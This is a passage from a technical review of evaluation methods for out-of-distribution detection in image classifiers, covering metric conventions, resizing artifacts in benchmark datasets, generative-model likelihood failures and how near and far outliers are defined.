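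Software libraries also differ in how they assign the positive label. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, part of a Python library for OOD detection, labels outliers as positive, but its documentation for FPR95 cites Liang and colleagues' paper, which labels them as negative. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* avoids this problem by requiring the user to state which label is positive. In a paper, the clearest solution is to name both groups, as *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* does with FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD means outliers with a semantic shift. This notation also works for tests that count only correctly classified ID images as positive.

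Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", which is the average of the two error rates at the same threshold:

P_e = 0.5 · (1 − TPR) + 0.5 · FPR

At a TPR of 95%, the detection error equals 2.5% plus half the FPR95, so it adds no information beyond the FPR95. An FPR95 of 34.7% becomes a detection error of 19.9%, and an FPR95 of zero becomes 2.5%. Both error rates are weighted by 0.5, which assumes that outliers are as common as ID images. The detectors library lets the user change that assumption and can search for the threshold with the smallest error.

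### When outliers are rare

How useful a detector is in practice depends heavily on how common outliers are. If π is the share of outliers among incoming images and OOD is positive, then

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

In the outlier exposure paper, the softmax baseline for CIFAR-10 had an average false-alarm rate of 34.9% at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. On a set of 100 outliers and 9,900 ID images, it would catch 95 outliers and also flag about 3,455 ID images, giving a precision (the share of flagged images that are outliers) of 2.7%. Outlier exposure lowered the false-alarm rate to 9.5%, which on the same set would mean about 940 false alarms and a precision of only 9.2%.

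The same two detectors look very different under other mixes:

| Share of outliers | Precision at 34.9% FPR | Precision at 9.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 91% |
| 1 in 6 (the paper's mix) | 35% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

For half of the flags to be correct when 1% of images are outliers, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1%.

Liang and colleagues used the other convention, with ID as the positive class, when they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against crops from Tiny ImageNet. The softmax baseline had an FPR95 of 34.7%, almost the same as above, but in the stream of 10,000 images it would raise 495 false alarms instead of 3,455 and catch 65 outliers instead of 95. ODIN, with an FPR95 of 4.3%, would catch 96 outliers and also raise 495 false alarms, because this convention fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. Even a detector that caught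 all 100 outliers at this threshold would have a precision of only 17%.

A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images probably raises too many false alarms for a system in which outliers are rare. Accepting 99% instead would cut the false alarms to 99, but FPR95 does not measure how many outliers the detector would still catch at that threshold.

Benchmarks can't report deployment precision because nobody can know in advance how common outliers will be in someone else's system. The TPR and FPR at a stated threshold are more useful than an AUPR for estimating that precision, because anyone can put them into the formula with their own value of π. The estimate depends on the assumption that the real outliers resemble those in the test.

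### The threshold still has to come from somewhere

Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but a deployed detector needs one. If OOD is the positive class, a system that tolerates false alarms on at most 5% of ID images uses only the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is 5% or less. That part contributes at most 5 percentage points to the AUROC, so two detectors could differ greatly there and still have almost the same AUROC.

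Liang and colleagues report a similar case, in which they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with shrunken Tiny ImageNet images. ODIN reduced the FPR95 (ID positive) from 45.6% to 25.5%, but AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%, and AUPR-In fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%. Someone who looked only at AUPR-In would miss the large improvement in FPR95. It matters here that Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings to minimise FPR95. Zhang and colleagues choose settings by AUROC, which favours detectors that rank well overall.

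FPR95 is closer to practice because it refers to a single threshold. Under the ID-positive convention, a developer can set that threshold from ID images alone, but the OOD-positive convention requires the test outliers. The OOD-positive FPR95 is therefore not the error rate of a detector that someone could have configured beforehand. It is still a reasonable way to compare detectors, and it directly measures the burden of false alarms on operators.

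Even the ID-positive version is slightly optimistic, because the standard calculation sets the threshold on the same test images it then scores. A developer would set the threshold on one sample and apply it to new images. With a sample of 1,000, a threshold meant to accept 95% of ID images will usually accept between 93.6% and 96.4%, from random variation alone. That error is small compared with the differences between detectors, but a change in the ID images, such as from a new camera, could shift the acceptance rate much further.

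A different proposal is to measure how sensitive the errors are to the choice of threshold. The metric is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), and pytorch-ood computes it in three steps:

1. It rescales the scores so that the lowest in the test is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. With OOD as positive, it plots the FPR and the false negative rate (1 − TPR) against the threshold and takes the area under each curve.
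3. It averages the two areas, so lower is better.

The area under the FPR curve equals the mean rescaled score of the ID images, and the other area equals one minus the mean for the outliers. This gives a simpler formula, up to small rounding from the finite number of thresholds:

AUTC = ½ · [1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)]

In the eight-image example, the rescaled means are 0.25 for ID images and 0.69 for outliers, so the AUTC is 28%. A detector that scored every ID image 0 and every outlier 1 would have an AUTC of zero, and almost any threshold would work for it. AUTC penalises a detector that separates the two groups by only a tiny gap, which a threshold could easily miss, even though its AUROC is perfect.

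But AUTC depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the most obvious outlier in the example scored 7 instead of 0.7. Rescaling would then squeeze the other seven scores towards zero and worsen the AUTC from 28% to 37%, even though the detector would separate a true outlier more clearly from the other images. AUROC and both versions of FPR95 would stay the same. Many detection scores, including the energy score, have no upper or lower limit, so a few extreme images could have a large effect on AUTC.

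Whether the scale of the scores should matter depends on how developers set thresholds. If a developer sets the threshold at a fixed percentile of the ID scores, rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change any decisions, so AUTC measures something irrelevant to that developer. AUTC is more relevant when there is too little ID data to estimate that percentile well, because a wide gap between ID and OOD scores then leaves room for error in the threshold. It seems best to report AUTC alongside a rate at a fixed threshold rather than in place of one.

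### Averages over datasets

A mean over several outlier datasets can hide large differences between them. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Liang and colleagues' softmax baseline had FPR95s (ID positive) between 35% and 46% on five sets of photographs, with a mean of 39%, and below 2% on the two sets of random noise. Including the noise lowers the mean to 28%, even though the detector's performance on photographs is unchanged.

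Averaging AUROC across types of outlier can also hide a result worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of faces. The AUROC was 58% when the outliers were textures and 40% when they were scenes. The mean is 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the score was somewhat informative for textures, and scenes tended to score higher than faces. The energy score had the reverse pattern, with 45% on textures and 64% on scenes.

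When OOD is the positive class, averaging FPR95 across outlier datasets causes another problem. The threshold that catches 95% of house numbers generally differs from the one that catches 95% of textures, so the mean combines rates from different thresholds and is not the false-alarm rate of any single detector setting. When ID is the positive class, the threshold depends only on the ID images, so it is the same for every outlier dataset and the mean describes a single detector setting.

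Averaging over a fixed list of datasets makes it harder to report results selectively. Yang and colleagues complained in the first OpenOOD paper that some methods came with results only for the datasets on which they did well. Zhang and colleagues keep the fixed list but average the easier and harder outliers separately, and publish the results for individual datasets online. This solves most of the problem with averaging for readers who consult the full results, but leaderboards and abstracts still tend to encourage comparisons of a single mean.

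### Training runs

Training a classifier involves randomness, such as in the network's initial weights and the order of the images, so two runs of the same procedure produce different networks and different AUROCs. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged their outlier exposure results over 10 runs. The first version of OpenOOD used one run per method. Version 1.5 uses three runs for every dataset except ImageNet-1K, and gives standard deviations.

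The standard deviations are often as large as the differences that papers report as progress. On CIFAR-10 with the easier outliers, the mean AUROC in version 1.5 was 90.7% for the maximum softmax probability and 91.2% for energy, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.9 points. A single run could easily have reversed their order. The nearest-neighbour score was more clearly ahead of both, at 93.0% with a deviation of 0.1 points. The least stable method was OpenGAN, which trains an additional network to recognise outliers from the classifier's features and had a mean of 54.6% with a deviation of 15.5 points.

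These deviations somewhat overstate the uncertainty when both detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they compute scores from an already trained classifier. Researchers can apply both to the same three networks, and one detector may have the higher AUROC on every network even though both AUROCs vary between runs. Seeing this requires the difference between the two AUROCs on each network, which can't be recovered from the separate means and deviations. Three runs are also very few for estimating a standard deviation.

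For ImageNet-1K, where training takes a lot of compute, Zhang and colleagues tested post-hoc detectors on ready-made classifiers from torchvision, a public software library, and reported no standard deviations. Repeating the training with new random starting values would show only part of how training affects the results. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) attributes the poor OOD detection of torchvision classifiers to the way their developers trained them, and a problem in the training recipe would recur in every run. Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 56 training recipes for one network design is a better check on the effect of training because it varies the recipe.

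## How did image artifacts make early tests too easy?

After 2017, many CIFAR papers adopted outlier sets made by shrinking large photographs to CIFAR's size. The shrinking accidentally left noise that the ID images from CIFAR lack, so a detector could find the outliers by detecting the noise.

### How the outlier sets were built

Liang and colleagues assembled these sets to test ODIN. The outliers had to match CIFAR's image size of 32×32 pixels. They made two sets from Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images, one by cropping a random patch of that size from each image and the other by downsampling the whole image. They did the same with LSUN's test images and downsampled all 8,925 images in iSUN, another collection of scenes.

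They also generated two sets of 10,000 noise images, which look nothing like photographs. For uniform noise, they drew every colour value at random between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise, they drew values with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, then clipped them to the same range, which leaves about 62% of them at exactly 0 or 1.

The cropped sets are also unlike CIFAR, where an object usually fills the frame. A small patch of a bedroom photograph may show only a piece of wall. Liang and colleagues measured each set's statistical distance from CIFAR-100 and found that the cropped sets tended to be farther away than the resized ones. The resized sets had a less obvious flaw, although their smaller distance made them look like the harder test.

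Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels wide to 32 replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with a single pixel. A careful method averages the block, while nearest-neighbour interpolation, a cruder method, keeps one pixel and discards the other 63. Suppose one row of the photograph crosses a striped curtain, alternating between three black pixels and three white ones. Averaging each run of eight pixels gives greys that are 38%, 50% and 63% white, roughly how the curtain would look from a distance. Keeping only every eighth pixel gives black, black, white, black, black, white, a pattern of hard stripes that isn't on the curtain. This error, called aliasing, appears as jagged edges and speckle in photographs with a lot of fine detail.

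### A detector that knows nothing about content

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, a paper mainly about a new detector, noticed this noise in the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets and blamed "broken image operations". To find out how much it gave away, they wrote a score that uses no neural network and no information about classes. It starts from the total variation of an image, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

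TV(x) = Σ_(i,j) (x_i − x_j)²

A row of four grey pixels with the values 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 has a total variation of 0.02. For 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, it is 1.10. The smoothness score is the distance from the average total variation of the M training images:

S(x) = | TV(x) − (1/M) Σ_m TV(x_m) |

An image gets a high score if it is much rougher than a typical CIFAR-10 image, or much smoother. These were the results with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset:

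| Outliers | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 95.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 90.5% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |
| Interpolated images | 66.2% |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.1% |

For comparison, Liang and colleagues had tested two CIFAR-10 networks on resized LSUN. The softmax baseline had AUROCs of 95.4% and 93.9%, and ODIN raised them to 99.2% and 95.4%. A few lines of arithmetic scored higher than the baseline on both networks and slightly higher than ODIN on one. A high AUROC on this set is therefore no evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar content, although the networks could have reached theirs without relying on the noise.

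Tack and colleagues built the two replacement sets marked FIX. For LSUN (FIX), they drew 1,000 images at random from each of the ten classes in LSUN's training set. For ImageNet (FIX), they drew 10,000 images from ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, after removing the classes airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10. They shrank both sets with the standard resizing function of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The smoothness score then fell to around chance, and slightly below it on LSUN (FIX), because the scenes in that set tend to be closer to the average CIFAR roughness than CIFAR's own test images are.

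Tack and colleagues changed the photographs as well as the resizing, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of resizing. This probably matters little for LSUN, where the old and new sets show the same ten kinds of scene. It may matter more for ImageNet, because ImageNet (FIX) and Tiny ImageNet have different classes.

### Changing only the interpolation

Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, removed this doubt by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN test images in four ways with Pillow, a Python image library. The table shows the share of these outliers that each detector accepted as ID on a CIFAR-10 classifier, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Bicubic and Lanczos interpolation are more complex ways of averaging pixels.

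| Detector | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

The Gram-matrix detector checks whether correlations among a network's features in each layer match those of the training images. It looked almost perfect on the crudely shrunken scenes but was the worst of the four detectors on those shrunk with bicubic interpolation. Layers near the input respond to edges and texture, which probably explains why aliasing helped it so much. AMP, the paper's own method, which compares a classifier's predictions across several reference images, also did about twice as well with the artifacts as without them.

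All four detectors also did worse without the artifacts on a CIFAR-100 classifier. Energy accepted 52% of the nearest-neighbour images and between 81% and 85% of the others. The choice of interpolation can therefore change both how good the detectors look and which one looks best.

*Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reported that the linear interpolation common in earlier work caused severe aliasing, and switched to Lanczos. This seems to conflict with the table, where bilinear images were about as hard as Lanczos ones. The likely reason is that libraries implement linear interpolation differently. Pillow averages over all the pixels it merges, while some other libraries blend only the four nearest to each sampling point.

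With Lanczos resizing, ODIN lost most of its lead over the baseline on LSUN. Its AUROC was 86.8% against the baseline's 86.3% on one of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, and 90.3% against 90.2% on another. In the original tests on resized LSUN, it had beaten the baseline by 3.8 and 1.5 points. Those tests used different networks, though, and ODIN's results depend on how researchers choose its settings, so the artifacts may account for only part of the change.

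### House numbers and the likelihood reversal

SVHN does not have this resizing problem, but the smoothness score still reached 85.9% on it. Its house-number images are mostly plain backgrounds with a few soft edges, so they are probably much smoother than CIFAR photographs. Experiments with generative models showed that this kind of difference can strongly affect a detector.

A generative model learns a probability density over whole images instead of sorting them into classes. It seems well suited to OOD detection, because an image with a low density under a model of CIFAR-10 ought to be unlike CIFAR-10. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with Glow, a generative model that can compute the density exactly. The paper reported densities in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density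 divided by the 3,072 numbers in an image, so lower values mean higher density. After Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Over a whole image the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about 2^3300 times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

The entire distribution of house numbers was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images could not explain this. The shift was present throughout training, and two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. Models trained on clothing gave handwritten digits higher likelihood than clothing, and models trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers higher likelihood than faces. But a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihood, so the effect does not run in both directions.

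Hendrycks and colleagues found the same reversal with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Trained on CIFAR-10 and scored by likelihood, it had an AUROC of 15.8% on SVHN, which their outlier exposure method raised to 75.8%. Because 15.8% is far below chance, the likelihoods separate the two datasets fairly well, but in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC on SVHN to 84.2%, but would lower it on Places365 from 74.8% to 25.2%.

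Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the reversal to the simplicity of house-number images. They ranked a dozen datasets by their likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model. Single-colour images ranked highest, followed by characters, digits and clothing on black backgrounds. Random noise ranked lowest. In a second experiment, they averaged noise images over blocks ranging from single pixels to the full 32-pixel width, varying only the block size. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

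They then measured complexity as the size of an image after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with likelihood was stronger than −0.9. File size alone would therefore detect outliers about as well, or as badly, as the likelihood does. Their corrected score subtracts it:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. On SVHN, the correction raised the AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% with Glow and to 92.9% with PixelCNN++.

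The correction helped much less with outliers that resemble CIFAR-10 in complexity. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow and only from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++. Even the 73.6% is too high, because Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10 training images as the ID data. When they treated CIFAR-10 test images as outliers, Glow's corrected score still had an AUROC of 61.8%, so part of the apparent success came from distinguishing training images from new ones.

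Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why normalizing flows such as Glow assign high likelihoods to simple images. A flow processes an image in layers that each predict some of the pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when the predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours whatever the picture shows, so a flow trained on clothing can predict the pixels of a handwritten digit without having seen one.

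A flow's layers also pass information to each other. In one experiment, each layer had to predict the whole top or bottom half of the image from the other half. Later layers still reconstructed the hidden half of an unfamiliar digit almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded information about one half into the other. Flows can separate two datasets when trained to do so, but the usual training objective does not require it. Kirichenko and colleagues got better detection by training flows on features from an object-recognition network instead of on pixels.

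The two explanations fit together well because plain images are the easiest to predict from neighbouring pixels, and house numbers are plainer than photographs of dogs and trucks. Neither explanation depends much on what the images show.

### What happens when the house numbers vary

After these failures, CIFAR-10 against SVHN became a popular benchmark, and many new detectors scored almost perfectly on it. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, asked whether these detectors were equally good. Their protocol, Evaluation via Generation, varies the outliers to find versions that a detector mistakes for ID images.

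They used three kinds of variation. The first rotates, shifts, scales and shears a house number, and the second changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. For the third, they trained an image generator on SVHN and used it to make new house numbers. The search starts from random settings and changes them in small steps, favouring changes that lower the detector's OOD score. It keeps the lowest-scoring image from each run of 2,000 steps. Yoon and colleagues then computed the AUROC again with these worst cases as the outliers. The results for the seven detectors that did best on the original images were:

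| Detector | Original SVHN | Moved or rotated | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| ROWL | 99.7% | 67.5% | 96.9% | 65.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| SNGP | 99.4% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| SSD | 98.9% | 63.1% | 93.6% | 47.9% |

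On the original test, all seven detectors scored within a percentage point of each other. On recoloured house numbers, their scores differed by as much as 51 points. The Mahalanobis detector confidently accepted images with a pink or cyan tint, although CIFAR-10 has no digit classes. CSI held up best, probably because its training already includes similar transformations. But it had no such lead when the outliers were celebrity faces, and its AUROC fell from 89.0% on the original faces to 48.4% on generated ones.

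These results are worst cases from a search aimed at each detector separately, so they do not measure how often a detector would fail on ordinary house numbers. A detector whose AUROC fell to 48.4% after thousands of attempts to fool it could still have a low error rate in normal use. However, the results show that the original SVHN images were too easy to reveal large differences between the detectors.

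### Do low-level cues make a test worthless?

A detector is right to flag an aliased image of a bedroom, because the image shows none of the CIFAR-10 classes. That does not mean the detector would also flag an unfamiliar animal in a clean photograph.

Low-level cues also occur in real deployments, where a fogged lens or failing sensor changes the pixels and an operator may well want a warning. Detectors that catch subtle changes in content can miss these cruder ones. Wang and colleagues included a test set of 10,000 images, each a single flat colour, as a covered camera might produce. On one CIFAR-100 network, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of only 62.7% on these images and ODIN had 51.2%, close to guessing. Their own method, which also uses the network's earlier layers, had 96.7%. But on the Lanczos-resized LSUN scenes it had 72.5%, slightly below the baseline's 73.0%.

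A detector can also fail to use an obvious low-level difference, so a test with such cues is not easy for every detector. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* includes results for the softmax baseline on CIFAR-100 classifiers, with MNIST as the outlier dataset. MNIST's greyscale digits differ from colour photographs in almost every respect, yet the AUROC was 76.8% on one network and 71.2% on another. Both scores were lower than the same networks' scores with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, which were 79.6% and 78.4%.

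A better question is whether the cue would exist in a working system. There, familiar and unfamiliar scenes usually pass through the same camera and resizing code, so aliasing that affects only the outliers is a product of the benchmark. The plainness of house numbers is different, because a real camera would record it too. Reporting a score that ignores image content, such as the smoothness score, alongside the detectors' results would at least show how much of a test can be solved with simple pixel statistics.

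### Are the old sets still in use?

Five years after the repaired sets came out, new papers still commonly used the old dataset names. *LoD* (2025) and *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) both tested on cropped and resized LSUN. In *TSRE* (2025), three of the four outlier sets for CIFAR-100 were resized LSUN, cropped LSUN and iSUN.

The habit continued in 2026. *TASTE* (2026) calls a selection that includes SVHN, LSUN and iSUN "standard practice", and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses resized LSUN and iSUN, citing earlier work for its choice of iSUN version. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) still includes Gaussian noise among its outliers for CIFAR-10. A name such as "LSUN-resize" does not specify the interpolation method, and researchers can avoid the aliasing by resizing the original images themselves. But those who follow earlier papers closely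 are likely to reuse the earlier files.

The way a set was prepared may still affect results. *Catalyst* (2026) includes four scene datasets among its outliers for CIFAR-10. Its best variant with a nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 99.6% on cropped LSUN, 97.6% on iSUN and 97.5% on resized LSUN, but only 92.1% on Places365. Some Places365 photographs contain objects from CIFAR-10's classes, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, a mean that includes the three easier scene sets overstates the detector's performance.

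Other recent work has dropped these sets, which have a known resizing fault. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the OpenOOD benchmark, whose CIFAR tests use neither LSUN nor iSUN. These tests still allow other shortcuts. OpenOOD's easier outliers for CIFAR are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365, which the paper acknowledges differ substantially from CIFAR in low-level statistics as well as in content.

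## What makes an outlier dataset near or far?

Researchers call outliers that resemble the training data near-OOD and outliers that clearly do not far-OOD. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no class for leopards or house numbers, but a leopard looks much more like the cats and dogs in its training set than a house number does. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 usually counts as near-OOD and SVHN as far-OOD.

The distinction matters because a detector can be good at one kind and poor at the other. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) report results for both pairs in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of 89.9% on SVHN and 86.4% on CIFAR-100. The Gram-matrix detector did much better on SVHN, at 99.5%, but much worse on CIFAR-100, at 79.0%. Winkens and colleagues also argue that near outliers are more common in practice. A system that looks for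 diseases in medical images will often receive images of patients with unusual combinations of conditions, but rarely images from a completely broken sensor.

Researchers have classified outlier datasets as near or far by what the images show, by a measured distance from the in-distribution dataset, and by how poorly detectors perform on them. These criteria often give different results for the same dataset.

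### Sorting by content

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the ID data only in what they show, and far-OOD datasets as those that also have an obvious covariate shift. With MNIST as the ID dataset, they counted both printed letters and pictures of clothing as near because their background style is similar to MNIST's. Clothing is unrelated to handwritten digits, so "near" mostly describes style here.

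In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues judge nearness by what images show as well as by their style. They treat CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near to CIFAR-10 because all three show specific objects, and digits, textures and scenes as far. Sorting whole datasets this way is coarse, since CIFAR-100 contains leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10's cats, but also oak trees and oranges, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10.

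### Measuring confusion

Openness, an older measure from open-set recognition, compares the number of classes in training with the number in the test, regardless of what the classes look like. Liang and colleagues instead measured a statistical distance between datasets from their raw pixels. Winkens and colleagues object that pixel distances can only identify nearly identical images. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel if the dog has moved.

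Their alternative is the confusion log probability (CLP), which measures how often a classifier mistakes the outliers for ID images even after training on both. It takes three steps:

1. Merge the two datasets and train five classifiers to tell all the classes apart (110 classes for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together).
2. Give the classifiers outlier images that were not in the training set, and average the five probabilities for each class.
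3. Add up the probability on the ID classes, average it over the outliers, and take the logarithm.

As a formula,

CLP = log [ (1/|D|) · Σ_(x in D) Σ_(k in C) c_k(x) ]

where D is the set of test outliers, C is the set of ID classes, and c_k(x) is the average probability of class k for image x. If the classifiers put 45% of their probability on CIFAR-10 classes when given pictures from one CIFAR-100 class, the CLP of that class is log 0.45, or −0.8. A value closer to zero means a nearer outlier.

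The table gives the lowest and highest CLP of any outlier class in each pair, with the same values converted back to probabilities:

| ID dataset | Outliers | CLP | Probability on ID classes | Softmax AUROC | Gram-matrix AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% | 89.9% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% | 86.4% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% | 77.1% | 67.9% |

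With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the farthest CIFAR-100 class is almost as far away as the nearest house-number digit, while the nearest CIFAR-100 class is very hard to tell from CIFAR-10 even with training. Winkens and colleagues therefore label this pair "near & far" and use "near" only for the reverse pair, where CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 is the outlier dataset. A single AUROC for all of CIFAR-100 combines very different cases. The training method Winkens and colleagues propose, which pushes the features of different images apart, improved AUROC most, by 18 points, on outliers with a CLP between −5 and 0.

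Computing CLP requires labelled outliers and five new classifiers for every pair of datasets. These classifiers also train on the outliers, which a detector does not. A network trained on both digits and trucks can easily tell them apart, but one trained only on trucks may still give a digit a high probability of being a truck. CLP is therefore better understood as a measure of how alike the images are than as a prediction of how well a detector will perform.

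### Holding out classes from one dataset

In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) objected to using separate datasets as outliers at all. They argued that OOD detection is only meaningful for a stated task, because the task determines which changes matter. A kitchen with a bed in it is anomalous for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should recognise the bed, and flagging it because of the odd setting would be a bias. They concluded that the outliers for object recognition should be new kinds of object, and that differences in cameras or image compression should not help to find them.

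They recommended training a classifier on nine of CIFAR-10's classes, using the tenth as the outliers, and repeating this for each class. The outliers then come from the same source as the ID images. Using each class in turn also makes the result less likely to depend on one lucky choice of outliers.

To show how much this changes the task, they built a detector that models only the colour values of individual pixels. On four of five outlier sets from Liang and colleagues' tests, its average precision (an AUPR with outliers as the positive class) was between 97% and nearly 100%. On the held-out CIFAR-10 classes it was 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The softmax baseline averaged 35% on those classes. It reached 49% when deer were the outliers but only 14% for automobiles, probably because the classifier had trained on trucks.

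Ahmed and Courville also proposed finer tests within five groups of ImageNet classes. The results for the softmax baseline were:

| Group | Classes | Classifier accuracy | Average precision | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 6 | 88% | 43% | 17% |
| Hounds | 12 | 85% | 24% | 8% |
| Cars | 10 | 77% | 22% | 10% |
| Snakes | 9 | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| Spiders | 6 | 68% | 21% | 17% |

Holding out one spider leaves the classifier only five classes to learn. Zhang and colleagues object that such splits shrink the problem too much to represent real applications. OpenOOD instead keeps the whole ID dataset and includes at least one near-OOD dataset from the same source, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10. This keeps the problem at full size, but only part of the near-OOD group meets Ahmed and Courville's standard. Tiny ImageNet, the other near-OOD dataset for CIFAR-10, comes from a different collection.

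### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

With a large enough image collection, researchers can hold out classes as outliers without training on fewer classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) did this in *Open-Set Recognition* with the Semantic Shift Benchmark. In its largest test, classifiers are trained on all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, and the outliers come from a cleaned version of the full ImageNet database that has about 11,000 classes. Vaze and colleagues selected 1,000 new classes as an "Easy" set and another 1,000 as a "Hard" set, according to how similar in meaning they are to the training classes. Both sets would have the same openness because they have the same number of classes.

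The benchmark also includes datasets of bird species, car models and aircraft types. Their classes are precisely defined, unlike those in many general photo collections.

In the same paper, Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on their own classes were usually better at detecting new ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 on the older, small open-set benchmarks. Across different architectures on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for the Hard set and 0.63 for the Easy set, and within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 for both. The table above shows a similar tendency, since the softmax baseline beat chance by the largest factors on hounds and fungi, the two groups with the most accurate classifiers.

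Their explanation relies on calibration, meaning that a classifier's 70% predictions are right about 70% of the time. More accurate classifiers are probably better calibrated, so a low probability from them should be a more reliable sign of an outlier. But calibration concerns only images from the known classes and doesn't constrain the probabilities a classifier gives to other images. The argument therefore makes the correlation plausible but doesn't account for its strength.

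Higher classification accuracy does not always come with better outlier detection. Ahmed and Courville trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with random parts of each image blanked out. Accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, while average precision on held-out classes went from 34.9% to 34.4%. That drop is within the variation between runs, so it shows at most that the extra accuracy did not help. Zhang and colleagues found that two transformers with about 81% accuracy on ImageNet had no clear advantage in detection over a ResNet-50 with 76%. They suspect that existing detectors suit ResNets better.

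Given this correlation, some of the reported progress in open-set recognition probably came from comparing new methods with poorly trained baselines. Vaze and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied image distortions and other standard improvements, and used its largest logit as the score. This beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave the leading specialised method the same improvements, its advantage over the ordinary classifier almost disappeared.

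### Sorting by detector performance

OpenOOD sorts the outliers for CIFAR by content but those for ImageNet by how well detectors do on them. Zhang and colleagues say that ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too diverse for outliers to be sorted by content. The near group for ImageNet consists of SSB-hard, which contains 980 classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and NINCO, a set of hand-checked images. The far group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a set drawn from a large public photo collection.

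For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues put datasets in the near group because detectors did badly on them. They report that near-OOD detection "remains more challenging", and every detector in their main results has a lower AUROC on the near group. It would be circular to use these results as evidence that near outliers are harder.

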